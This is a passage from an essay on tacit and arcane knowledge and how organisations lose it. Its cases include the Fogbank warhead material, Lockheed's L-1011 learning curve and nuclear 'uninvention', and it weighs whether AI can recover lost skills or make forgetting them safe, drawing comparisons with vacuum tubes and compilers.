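1. People show tacit knowledge in what they do, even when they can't describe it.
2. What they do leaves records, such as code, messages and medical images.
3. Machine learning can find patterns in those records without anyone stating a rule.
4. A system that has learned the patterns can do the work, or guide other people through it.

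If all four are true, AI can take in what a few experts know and spread it to everyone else.

The third premise has the most support. In the 1980s, programmers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules, which left out whatever the specialists could not say. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, explains that neural networks don't need specialists to put their knowledge into words. A network makes guesses, receives feedback and adjusts the weights of its internal connections until it guesses well. Collins, a long-standing critic of AI, accepts that this is much closer to how people pick up a culture. He also recalls that Hubert Dreyfus wrongly predicted that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus had good reasons to think that grandmasters don't play by calculation, but a computer could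 win without playing the way they do.

The call-centre study is the main workplace evidence for the whole argument. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a commentary, cites the researchers' explanation that the assistant captured the tacit knowledge of the best agents and passed it to newer ones. The newer agents probably learned some of it, since they stayed faster when the assistant was down. *Borrowed expertise* replies that such work is mostly information retrieval, and that expertise strictly means judgement about new and uncertain cases. But if the best agents' knowledge was tacit, a machine did capture it, and defining expertise as whatever machines have not yet captured will not prevent them from capturing more.

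Whether AI can recover relational knowledge depends on which records exist. Circuit diagrams of the TEA laser do not show the length of the wire, so a model trained only on them could not learn that the length mattered. Photographs of working and failed lasers would show the length, and a model might find the pattern even though no builder had recognised it. AI could therefore recover some knowledge that people did not know they had. It will do worse with things that people say only in conversation or deliberately keep to themselves.

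Machines can also do tasks that require somatic skill in people, such as riding a bicycle. But a robot rides using its own sensors and reactions, so it preserves the result of the skill more than the skill itself. A person still has to learn to ride with a human body.

Collins and Thorne expect AI to struggle with collective knowledge. Collins once sent a group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but they all recognised it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, the style seemed wrong, and the same few people kept citing one another. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to other physicists, and that AI models have no access to those conversations.

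But several of these clues appear in print, and Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach similar verdicts from written sources. They object that a model judging by what is common in the literature would dismiss every radical idea, whereas physicists know that an outsider is occasionally right. This would be a serious flaw in a system that only counted how often ideas appear, but a model that can follow the physics can also assess the argument. Collins and Thorne expect AI will soon be able to learn from speech too, and they then worry about who will decide which conversations it learns from.

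Collective standards also change, so a model has to be updated to match them. If people stop doing the work altogether, they no longer revise those standards through practice, and the model can learn only the old standards or whatever replaces them.

### What the records leave out

The second premise is the weakest, because records of what people did seldom show what they avoided. Imagine an engineer who never restarts two machines together because doing so once corrupted a database. If nobody recorded the accident, the logs contain only years of separate restarts, which would look the same if they were just habit. An AI that copies the pattern without knowing the reason for it may restart both machines together when someone asks it to save time.

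AI can make up for some missing records by experimenting. Chess programs learned to beat any human by playing millions of games against themselves, with no human examples. Claude diagnosed the crashes at Anthropic by testing settings, without help from anyone who remembered the faulty option. It could probably discover the short wire the same way if it had a laser to test. An agent can also read the manual for a new programming language, run programs and learn from the errors. *Borrowed expertise* overlooks this when it claims that AI would be largely useless in a new language until people had written enough code in it.

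Experiments work when attempts take little time and do little harm, and success is easy to recognise. They are a poor way to learn which restart destroys the database, or how a machine behaves in a fault that occurs once in ten years. The only source for that knowledge may be someone who was there and remembers what happened.

### Knowledge that only a model holds

If everyone who could do a certain job had retired but an AI model could still do it, Collins would say that the model knows nothing, because machines don't share human social life. But he also thinks philosophers should start from the idea that knowing something means knowing how to do it, which makes it harder to explain why a machine that does the job doesn't have knowledge. The practical consequences depend less on whether we call the model's ability knowledge than on who needs it and what for.

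Thornton criticises Collins for treating a human skill as less tacit once a machine can perform the same task. A robot typist on the other side of the world doesn't change how a human typist finds the keys. Similarly, a skill stored in a model's weights doesn't enable anyone to do the task unaided. A customer who only wants the task done loses nothing as long as the model is available, but the difference matters to someone who wants to be able to do it themselves.

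An AI model may still help people regain lost tacit knowledge. The accountants relearned their work from a program that followed fixed rules and came with a manual. A neural network has no such manual, and its weights are a vast set of numbers that would not teach anyone the job. People could, however, give the model a series of cases, watch what it did and ask it why. They would be in roughly the same position as the laser builders who visited a working machine, except that they could question the machine itself. They might learn the job well, or copy the equivalent of the short wire and accept a wrong explanation of it, since no experienced person would be left to correct them.

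If the company that owns the model withdraws it, customers lose both the service and this chance to study the model. An organisation that downloads a model with openly available weights can keep its copy, but it will need hardware and software that can still run the model, and somebody who remembers what the model was for.

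## How organisations forget knowledge that few people hold

Organisational forgetting is the loss of a group's ability to do something it once did, whether through turnover or lack of use. It can happen when the people who know how to do a task leave, even if nobody has forgotten anything. The danger is greatest when only a few people had the knowledge.

### Arcane knowledge and tacit knowledge

Arcane knowledge is specialised knowledge that few people hold and that is rarely needed. It may or may not be written down, so it is distinct from tacit knowledge, though people often confuse the two.

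| | Written down | Not written down |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people know it** | How to change a tyre | How to ride a bicycle |
| **Few people know it** | The manual for a discontinued machine | How to get good results from one particular old furnace |

People can learn a skill from a manual that nobody has opened for 30 years. Cycling needs no manual because millions of people can teach it. The skill of running the furnace is neither written down nor widely held. Suppose each person who has it independently has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody trains a successor. After ten years, the chance that a given person has left is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The chance that everyone with the skill has left is 42% if two people had it, and about 0.02% if 20 did.

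Those figures assume that people leave independently of one another. But when a company hires a team to open a plant, most of them may retire within a few years of each other. When a skill is rarely needed, the people who have it also get less practice, and newcomers have fewer chances to watch them. If AI takes over a common task such as debugging, and only a few specialists still do it by hand, knowledge that is now common could become arcane.

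### How the knowledge disappears

An organisation loses the most knowledge to retirement when it coincides with a gap in production. During the gap, experienced staff get no practice and new staff never see the work. By the time production resumes, the organisation may have nobody left who has done the work.

An organisation can also depend on knowledge held by its suppliers. The accounting firm that lost its fixed-asset software could pay the program's makers for help only because they were still in business. Closing an in-house production line causes similar trouble. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) refurbished the B61 bomb. NNSA tried to develop a substitute for one important material, overspent by $11 million and failed. It then went back to the original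 material, which it no longer made, and got enough only by taking it from other bombs it was dismantling.

Records can survive and still be of little use if nobody reads them. *Raiders of the Lost Archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes hundreds of boxes in a Denver vault from Rocky Flats, a plant that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989. The boxes contain laboratory notebooks, welding procedures and technical drawings, all on paper. Someone who wants one procedure has to know the boxes exist, find the right page and understand what its author took for granted.

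Organisations find it hardest to preserve a step that nobody knew was essential, such as keeping a wire short in the TEA laser. The best-documented industrial example also comes from work on nuclear weapons.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s. The plant stopped operating in the 1990s, and the government later dismantled all of it except a small pilot line. In 2000, NNSA began a programme to extend the warhead's life and needed more Fogbank. GAO found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

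NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which would allow two years to relearn the process. It planned to experiment on the pilot line in the meantime. It also considered a cheaper substitute but rejected it, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had already worked in nuclear tests, and partly because NNSA had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Yet NNSA had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that having made something once did not guarantee being able to make it again.

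The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches, and an emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time. The first refurbished warhead, due in September 2007, was finished a year later. These problems cost $69 million. About $22 million went on fixing production and $23 million on developing a substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

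Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, explained the cause in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on that article to describe how NNSA had lost nearly all its institutional knowledge of the material. Staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the product still came out wrong. Fogbank depended on an impurity in one of the ingredients, which modern purification removed. The original makers had never known that the impurity mattered.

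Better records would therefore not have been enough, because nobody in the 1980s could have written down why the process worked. Bringing back the retired staff might not have solved the problem either, although they might have noticed sooner that something about the ingredients had changed.

People disagree about how serious the loss was. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, by a group that campaigns on nuclear weapons, complains that others used the Fogbank trouble to argue for designing new warheads, when NNSA had only needed to give production some priority. NNSA said, in answers published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. GAO also blamed management for much of the delay, which almost exactly matched the delay in opening the plant. The $69 million was only about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA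 then expected the whole programme to cost.

Fogbank is good evidence that an organisation can forget how to make something important, but it is also an example of successful relearning. NNSA had a large budget, a surviving pilot line and old warheads that could stay in service for another year. A smaller organisation might have had to give up.

### What forgetting cost Lockheed

Economists have measured organisational forgetting in more ordinary manufacturing. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) used Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner of which the company built 250 between 1970 and 1984.

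Aircraft makers normally need less labour for each successive plane as their workers gain experience. Lockheed did too at first. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose, which should not happen if a company keeps everything it learns.

Benkard attributes much of the rise to lost experience. Demand for airliners was unstable, and Lockheed's output varied between four and 42 planes a year. When aircraft makers cut production, they lay off workers and often cannot rehire them. A union agreement made the disruption worse by giving existing staff priority for better jobs, so filling one vacancy could move up to ten people into unfamiliar work.

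The model has two equations. The first tracks the company's experience from month to month:

Eₜ = δEₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁

Here Eₜ is experience at the start of month t, q is the number of planes finished in a month and δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ were 1, experience would simply be the total number of planes built. The second equation gives the labour needed for each plane:

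L = A × E^θ

L is labour hours, A is a constant and θ measures how strongly experience reduces labour. Benkard estimated that δ was 0.96 and θ was −0.63. At a loss of 4% a month, a company that built nothing for a year would lose 39% of its experience (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39). Doubling its experience would cut the labour per plane by about 35%, because 2^−0.63 ≈ 0.65.

Suppose a company needs 300,000 hours per plane and then stops production for a year. Its experience falls to 0.61 of the old level, so the labour for the next plane rises by a factor of 0.61^−0.63, or about 1.36. That plane will take roughly 408,000 hours. If this labour had made up a third of the cost of a plane, the unit cost would rise by about 12%. The same calculation for other gaps gives these results:

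| Months without production | Experience left | Extra labour for the next plane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 78% | 17% |
| 12 | 61% | 36% |
| 24 | 38% | 85% |

Lockheed never stopped completely for as long as a year, so the longer gaps are extrapolations.

Forgetting also limits how efficient a company can become at a steady rate of production. At two planes a month, experience stops growing at 50 planes' worth, because the company then forgets 4% of it, or two planes' worth, each month and gains two. At one plane a month, experience stops growing at 25, and each plane takes about 55% more labour than at two a month. The company's total output over the decades has no lasting effect on these limits.

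Experience was also partly specific to the version of the plane being built. When Lockheed introduced a shorter version of the L-1011, only about 70% of what workers had learned on the other versions carried over. The first of the new planes would have needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type, even though both were built on the same production line.

Benkard considered a strike in late 1977 as another explanation, but output was already very low by then, and labour hours reached their second peak in March 1980, long after the strike ended. Allowing for forgetting removed about three-quarters of the error left by an ordinary learning curve. However, the study covers only one aircraft at one company, whose union rules probably made forgetting unusually fast. Benkard also inferred the loss from output and labour hours, without data on who had left or what they knew, so the study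 can't separate the effect of turnover from that of workers getting rusty.

Unlike NNSA, Lockheed had a large workforce building the L-1011 throughout, so the knowledge was not especially arcane and the company never lost the ability to make the plane. It only became slower. When an organisation does less of a task, it may lose efficiency first, well before it becomes unable to do the task at all.

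### Could a technology be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argued that even the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons could be partly lost. Most defence experts believed the weapons could not be uninvented because the basic physics is in public libraries, but MacKenzie and Spinardi replied that public physics is not enough to build one. If designers also need tacit skills, those skills could die out if everyone stopped designing and making the weapons for perhaps two generations. People could still build them again, but old documents would not be enough to copy from, so they would have to partly reinvent them.

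Part of the evidence comes from the wartime Manhattan Project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would run the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the theoretical problems would need about six people. The first plan for the laboratory was for 43 staff. Less than three years later it had about 3,000 technical staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised a colleague not to join because the job would be too easy.

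MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers said that even the best computer models were only approximations, and that they relied on judgement gained from working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. Other countries' experience also suggests that such judgement matters. The Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy an American design, but had to solve many of the practical problems again. Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much foreign equipment, but by 1991, after about 15 years, it had not built a weapon. A shortage of skilled people was one of its main difficulties.

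MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the weaknesses of this evidence. Most of the programmes had to produce their own nuclear material, which probably accounts for much of the time they took, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The designers had a motive to emphasise judgement, because it supported their case against a ban on nuclear testing. The missing knowledge may also have already been written down in fields such as metallurgy that the physicists did not know well.

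There are also reasons to expect reinvention to go faster than invention. Anyone starting again would know that the weapons can work and which general approaches succeeded. Civilian nuclear power would keep some of the relevant skills alive, and people can now buy computers and equipment to do work that the first laboratories had to do by hand. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out an easier route to a crude weapon.

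The Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear weapons without much personal contact with people who had done it before, which is the most serious evidence against the strong version of MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim. Losing the designers would delay a new programme but probably not stop a determined country, so "uninvented" is too strong a word. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves concluded that deliberate uninvention would take more than a loss of skill. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) develops this view, treating the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole system of materials, skills and institutions.

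A delay can still matter a great deal. Some strategists suggest that countries without nuclear weapons could deter one another by being able to rebuild them in a crisis. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the genie of nuclear knowledge ever be put back* quotes a paper by Ford, who warns that such skills can be "terribly hard to re-learn after a long absence". A country that needed ten years to rebuild its weapons would get little protection from that ability in a month-long crisis.

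### Recovering lost knowledge with AI

People have rebuilt a lot of lost knowledge without AI. Archaeologists, for example, have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that nobody can be sure these archaeologists strike the stone as the original makers did. That may matter to a historian, but the technique is good enough for someone who only wants a sharp edge.

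AI is making some kinds of lost knowledge much easier to recover. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), an AFP story, describes how Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to read a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. The model took six hours. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), it worked from a single blurry scan of a reproduction printed in 1969, and it transcribed the symbols and broke the code, tasks that different specialists usually do. Church had to learn "very little" about codebreaking.

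Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers and checked Church's solution. He told AFP in October 2026 that people using AI had solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

Ciphers are well suited to this because the symbols still contain the message, a computer can try many keys with little effort, and a wrong key usually produces nonsense. Codebreakers also still knew how to solve such puzzles. Church said that historians leave many ciphers alone because the work takes a long time and they have more important problems. In those cases AI helped more by doing slow work than by replacing lost expertise. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because too little relevant material survives.

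AI can help with unread archives for similar reasons. Researchers in Paris have trained a system to transcribe 14,600 pages of medieval Latin records from Notre-Dame cathedral, a job that would take people several decades. It reads between 88% and 94% of characters correctly. A company could transcribe its old paperwork the same way and then search it. At that level of accuracy, a search would probably find the page that describes a welding procedure, but a welder should check the original before relying on a temperature.

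Old software is an even better record than most documents, because the code determines what the program does. Many organisations depend on legacy code, meaning programs whose authors left long ago. An AI system can trace how such a program reaches a result and explain it in plain language. It can also rewrite the program in a modern programming language, run both versions on the same data and look for differences.

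A program's code may not show why it works as it does. Suppose a payroll program adds a day's pay each year for everyone hired before 1987. An AI system can find that rule in seconds, but it can't tell from the code alone whether the rule carries out a union agreement or is a mistake. The answer may be in a contract or a letter, or only in the memory of a retired payroll manager. The company can keep copying the rule without understanding it, but it will need to know the reason for the rule if someone proposes to remove it.

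### What the records cannot supply

If nobody recorded a fact, people have to rediscover it by experiment. An AI system might have helped with Fogbank by comparing the old and new ingredients and suggesting that the impurity mattered. Staff would still have had to make and test new batches, which takes time and money, unlike trying another guess at a cipher.

Sometimes people can't repeat the old test either. The United States stopped underground nuclear testing in 1992. Fogbank had already worked in real explosions, but NNSA could not test a substitute in one. It had to rely on computer models, which in 2000 were not good enough to show that another material would behave exactly the same way. By 2007 the models had improved enough for NNSA to try again. Better models can partly replace a lost test, but people then have to decide how far to trust them.

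Records can't restore a physical skill such as welding either, since people still have to practise it. Organisations can save some of this knowledge before people leave. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of training staff and a research centre that preserves its weapons records. It also makes sense to keep physical objects, because documents contain only what their authors noticed. A jar of the raw material used in the 1980s would have contained the impurity even though nobody knew to write it down.

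## Vacuum tubes, compilers and the argument that old skills can be let go

People don't miss most lost technical skills. In the 1920s, schools trained more than 20,000 people a year to operate the comptometer, a mechanical adding machine. Carlos Baquero explains in *The Last Solo Programmers* (Communications of the ACM) that an operator entered 233 by pressing three keys at once, and the machine immediately added it to the total. A skilled operator could add up a paper list of numbers much faster than people can today. The skill has gone, and shops scan barcodes instead.

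Many programmers expect the skill of writing code by hand to fall out of use. They usually compare AI with the compiler, which freed an earlier generation from writing a computer's basic instructions. Electronics engineers went through a similar change when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. Both changes happened long enough ago that we can see what became of the old skills.

### What tube makers and users knew

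A vacuum tube is a sealed container, usually glass, with almost no air in it. A heated part called the cathode gives off electrons, which fly across to a positively charged plate. In most tubes they pass through a wire grid on the way. A small change in the grid's voltage causes a large change in the current, so the tube can amplify a weak radio signal. Designers of early computers used tubes as switches.

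Making vacuum tubes took a lot of craft. Tube makers coated the cathode with metal oxides that release electrons easily when hot, and a trace of leftover gas could ruin the coating. They had to run wires through the glass without the joint cracking as it heated and cooled. After pumping out the air, they vaporised a little reactive metal inside to soak up any remaining gas. *Back to the Future* (2015), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, quotes Dev Palmer, who ran a DARPA programme on new tubes. Palmer calls the subject "infinitely deep" and says making a tube takes experts from many disciplines.

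Users needed different skills. Tube circuits ran at hundreds of volts, or thousands in a transmitter, and could hold a dangerous charge after the power was off. Tubes also wore out, so repairers learned to look for one that had stopped glowing, tap the glass and listen for the crackle of a loose part, or swap in spares until the set worked.

*The Long Goodbye* (2026), a history of the change to transistors, explains why computer builders had the hardest time. If a tube runs for an average of T hours before failing, and a machine stops when any one of its N tubes fails, the machine runs for about T ÷ N hours between failures. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes, and its engineers eventually reduced failures to about one every two days. On average, then, each tube failed only once in about 36,000 days, or nearly a century. The makers of UNIVAC, which went on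 sale in 1951, tested each batch of tubes by running them for a while, and often threw half of them away. They kept the best ones for the places where a fault would be hardest to find.

### From tubes to transistors

A transistor does the same job inside a solid piece of semiconductor, with no cathode to heat and no vacuum to maintain. Bell Laboratories demonstrated one in December 1947 and announced it the following June. Early transistors were fragile, noisy and unable to handle high frequencies, so the change took decades. The first commercial transistor radio went on sale in 1954. IBM had the engineers who built its tube-based 709 computer work on a transistor version, the 7090, which it delivered in November 1959. The 7090 ran about six times as fast as the 709 and cost roughly half as much to rent.

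By the 1970s, people who still depended on tubes had trouble buying them. Radio and television makers had been the main customers for ordinary tubes, and when they switched to transistors, many suppliers left the business. The US Defense Department set up a group in 1973 to deal with the shortage. *Vacuum Tube Availability Assessment Program* (Cosel, Huddleston and Peele, 1977) examined the problem for the Federal Aviation Administration, which still ran tube-based radio beacons for aircraft. It found that four types of tube in the beacon equipment were obsolete or out of supply, but three had solid-state replacements and the fourth had an electrical equivalent with a different base. Tubes were getting more expensive, but the agency didn't need anyone who could make those four types.

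Engineers had to learn new skills to use transistors, which are in some ways less forgiving than tubes. Loukides (2024), a radio amateur since the late 1960s, writes in *Vacuum Tubes and Transistors* that a high-power tube survives almost any mistake that doesn't melt it, whereas a transistor can fail if it exceeds its limits for a millionth of a second. High-power transistor amplifiers therefore contain sensors and computers that shut them down at the first sign of trouble. Loukides compares this change with AI only to argue that complex, fragile software needs automatic monitoring, and doesn't use the comparison to address whether people can safely forget old skills.

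### Where tubes survived, and what the loss of expertise cost

Engineers still use tubes when they need a lot of power at high frequencies, which would melt a chip. Every ordinary microwave oven contains one, and so do many radars and communications satellites. IEEE's *Electron Tubes* also lists particle accelerators, such as those at CERN. In 2015, DARPA said the US military had more than 200,000 tubes in service. Some guitarists, including Palmer, prefer the sound of a tube amplifier.

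The industry still shrank. Rhea, a trade journalist writing in the late 1990s, reported that between 1987 and 1996 the number of major American makers of microwave tubes fell from 12 to six, employment halved, and annual sales dropped from $588 million to $234 million. Military funding for tube technology also fell, from $35 million in 1993 to $10 million in 1999, according to a study led by the Naval Research Laboratory and described in *COTS may be failing high-end RF system development, Navy researchers warn* (Walsh, 2001).

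The clearest account of what followed is *High Power Microwave Tube Sustainability Improvement Technology Project Roadmap* (Hoover, Vandenberghe and Vanzant, 2009), a plan for the US military. More than 200 weapon systems used these tubes, and the makers could not keep up. For a dozen types of tube, the backlog grew from under 20 in 2004 to over 1,200 in 2008, and some orders took more than two years. Workers still did much of the assembly by hand, and nobody could detect a fault until a tube was complete. Typically, fewer than half of the tubes were usable. Many designs had a single supplier. C4ISRNET's *The risks facing the Pentagon's high-end electronics and radars* (2018) reported that the United States had only one domestic source of high-frequency travelling-wave tubes, a type of amplifier found mostly in older US electronic warfare systems.

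Hoover and colleagues blame these problems on erratic orders, inefficient equipment and a dwindling supply of materials, as well as lost skill. Of the 14 remedies they worked out with manufacturers, only one, costing $40,000, was mainly about documenting how workers did the job. Most of the others were for machines, automation or substitute parts. Low yields weren't new either, since UNIVAC's makers rejected half of their tubes when the craft was at its height. The people giving these warnings were also asking for money. Rhea's figures came from an industry group that wanted the Pentagon to double its research spending, and the 2009 plan was a list of projects that needed funding.

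Engineers who never learned about tubes may have lost something too. Qiu, Levush and colleagues (2009) complained in a magazine for microwave engineers that most people trained on solid-state electronics knew little or nothing about modern tubes, and so overlooked them even when they were the better choice. In one comparison they cite, a transistor amplifier used $14,000 more electricity a year than a tube amplifier of similar power. Several of the writers worked for tube makers, so they had a commercial interest in promoting tubes. Still, an engineer who doesn't know an option exists won't ask a specialist about it, and nobody will notice the wasted electricity.

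The remaining specialists kept the old craft alive and improved it. By 2009, tube amplifiers on satellites averaged 8 million hours of operation per failure, about nine times the figure for ENIAC's tubes. Newcomers have also found other ways to make tubes. DARPA's *Accelerating critical component manufacturing* (2025) describes Elve, a start-up that builds parts of travelling-wave tubes in layers, much as a 3D printer does. Elve's process takes weeks, whereas one tube often used to take 12 to 18 months to make. DARPA helped fund this work and has an interest in praising it, but Elve has also raised $15 million from investors and opened a factory.

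The decline in tube expertise therefore caused delays and extra expense for the American military, and probably led to some poor design choices. These losses were small compared with the benefits of modern electronics. They stayed small partly because the Pentagon kept buying tubes, which gave a few companies a reason to employ people who could make them.

### The priesthood and the compiler

A computer's processor carries out only simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or copying one into memory. In the early 1950s, programmers wrote these instructions as numbers or in assembly language, which gives each one a short name. A compiler is a program that translates code that is easier to write, such as X + Y, into the processor's instructions. It is an abstraction, a layer that lets people use a system without knowing how the level below works.

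John Backus led the IBM team that created FORTRAN, the first widely used language of this kind. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, calls programming at that time "a black art". Programmers relied on private tricks to fit their work into a tiny memory, and nobody could read anyone else's programs well enough to reuse them. Many came to see themselves as a priesthood guarding mysteries too complex for ordinary people. They welcomed help with clerical chores but ridiculed the idea that a machine could write an efficient program. Hardly anyone paid attention when Laning and Zierler at MIT got the first compiler for algebraic formulas running.

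Pride was only part of the reason for these doubts. Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that earlier systems had made programs run five or ten times slower, on machines that were very expensive to use. Enthusiasts had also oversold these systems, claiming they had an almost human ability to understand what users wanted.

But writing programs by hand was expensive too. Programmers usually cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If programmers and the computer cost the same and debugging took half the computer's time, programming and debugging made up three-quarters of their combined cost. Backus expected that share to rise as computers got cheaper.

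The team started work in early 1954 and thought at the end of that year that the compiler was about six months away, but did not release it until April 1957. They believed programmers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so they put most of their effort into making the compiled programs efficient. The compiler sometimes rearranged a calculation in ways its creators would not have thought of. It also had many bugs, which the team spent the summer fixing. A year after the release, a survey of 26 sites with the IBM 704 computer found that more than half were using FORTRAN for most of their problems.

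### What became of assembly skill

Programmers did not trust compilers at first. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, recalls experienced programmers who checked the assembly code that compilers produced, then gradually stopped. A small group kept writing assembly by hand, for example to get the most out of a games console, but very few newcomers learned it.

For some time, expert programmers could still outperform compilers. Haldar's *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers* cites a 1965 briefing in which the computer maker Honeywell admitted that a highly skilled assembly programmer could beat a compiler for COBOL, a language for business programs. Honeywell then asked how many such people an ordinary site needed. Compilers had also brought many more people into programming. A company could train someone to write useful COBOL in a few months, and scientists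 could write their own programs in FORTRAN. Programmers spent less time on memory addresses and more on what a program should do.

Zepcevski, in a history of programming methods, argues that languages such as FORTRAN and COBOL made software far more complex and made it much harder to verify that a program does what its programmers intended. However, that happened because more people were writing bigger programs, and knowing assembly better would hardly have prevented it. COBOL is a better example of a harmful loss of skill. It was once the easy new language, but the people who know it are now disappearing faster than the programs written in it. Baquero uses it as an example of how a skill can die out while people still depend on systems that need it.

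### The argument for letting go

Someone who takes these two cases as typical can argue as follows:

1. New tools have repeatedly made hard-won technical skills rare.
2. The loss of those skills did little lasting harm, and people gained far more than they lost.
3. AI is another tool of this kind.
4. The loss of the skills it replaces will therefore probably do little harm.

Osmani, in *The Factory Model*, supports the third premise with a longer history. Programmers moved from assembly to C, and then to languages that manage memory automatically. Each change felt disruptive at the time, but in hindsight Osmani sees them as steps in a single progression, with AI agents as the next step. Haldar thinks today's debate follows exactly the same pattern as the one about compilers, and some of Anthropic's engineers also compare AI with higher-level languages. Dash suggests that elegant handwritten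 code may end up like finely tuned assembly, which a few people still need in special situations.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks a fall in unassisted skill is harmful in itself. If psychologists had tested FORTRAN users on assembly in 1960, many would have failed. The result would have been accurate but hardly worrying, because they were writing programs they could never have finished in assembly. The quiz on the Trio library may one day seem as unimportant as that test. Experts also have a poor record of judging which of their skills a machine can replace. In 1954, expert programmers were certain that efficient programming required human invention, but by late 1958 FORTRAN was producing more than half the instructions that ran on the 704.

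The second premise is too broad, since forgetting harmed both the accounting firm and the makers of Fogbank. Even abstraction in software has caused harm. *Learning to code, 1990s vs 2026*, a developer's blog post, describes people who build websites without knowing which parts of their code run on their own server and which run in the visitor's browser. Some have put passwords or keys in the browser code, where anyone can find them. The next questions are therefore what kept the harm small when tubes and assembly declined, and whether the same conditions hold for AI users.

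### What kept the earlier losses small

Four conditions seem to have mattered most:

| Condition | Transistors | Compilers | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new method is reliable | Yes, after years of improvement | Yes, after months of fixes | Not always, but improving fast |
| Living experts understand it | Yes | Yes | They can read the code but cannot fully explain the model |
| Specialists keep the old skill where it is needed | Yes, though sometimes too few | Yes | So far |
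| People could rebuild the old skill | Mostly | Yes | Yes for languages, less so for a particular system |

It is unclear whether the speed of the change is a fifth condition. People had decades to get used to transistors and have had far less time to get used to AI. FORTRAN took over most of the work at many IBM sites within a year without obvious harm, so a fast change isn't necessarily dangerous. But there were only about 60 such sites in 1958, and far more depends on software today.

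### Is AI reliable enough?

A compiler follows fixed rules. It normally produces the same instructions from the same program and settings, so someone can reproduce a fault and correct it for everybody. Backus's team corrected faults this way in 1957. Customers reported them by telegram, post and telephone, the person responsible for the faulty part of the compiler found the error, and every site received correction cards. An AI agent may write different code each time it gets the same request, and it may repeat a similar mistake after someone has corrected the first one.

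People also give compilers and AI agents different kinds of instructions. A FORTRAN formula has one meaning, which programmers could look up in a 51-page manual. A request such as "let customers cancel their orders" doesn't specify whether they can still cancel once the parcel is in the post, so the agent has to ask or guess. It could build something its user did not want even if it never wrote a faulty line.

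These differences matter less than how often the code is wrong and whether anyone notices. Managers have always relied on human programmers, who also write different code on different days and misunderstand requests. Dash would let people stop reading AI-written code, but only if the code has to pass both automatic tests and human tests for which a named person is accountable.

AI is also improving quickly. In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, an engineer at a large technology company laments the loss of the craft and reports that colleagues trust AI's code so much that they hardly look at it. But the engineer thinks AI will probably improve fast enough to make mass deskilling "a non-issue", just as the lessons of assembly were "safely obsolete" by the time people were writing Python. This argument is worth taking seriously because early judgments of a tool can date quickly. FORTRAN was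 full of bugs when it was released in the spring of 1957, and about a year later it was the normal way of working.

But a better tool doesn't always mean fewer failures to deal with, as ENIAC's engineers knew. Suppose a company gives an AI agent 1,000 tasks a month and it gets 99% of them right, leaving ten failures. If the error rate falls to 0.1% and the company gives the agent 10,000 tasks a month, there are still ten failures. The staff who have to sort them out will have done less of the work themselves. A better agent could fix many of its own mistakes, but the ones that reach people would be the ones it could not find or fix.

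### Who understands the new method?

When the tube declined, engineers replaced one kind of human expertise with another. IBM's tube engineers learned to design with transistors, and customers could rely on those engineers. The same was true of compilers. Backus recalls that when FORTRAN produced surprising code, the team member who had written that part of the compiler could explain it. IBM also sent each site a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick. Customers could read it, though probably few read much of it.

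The developers of an AI model know how they trained it, but they usually can't trace why it wrote one line of code and not another. This may not matter much in practice, because the model produces ordinary code. A programmer can judge that code without understanding the model, just as they can review a colleague's work without understanding how the colleague's brain works.

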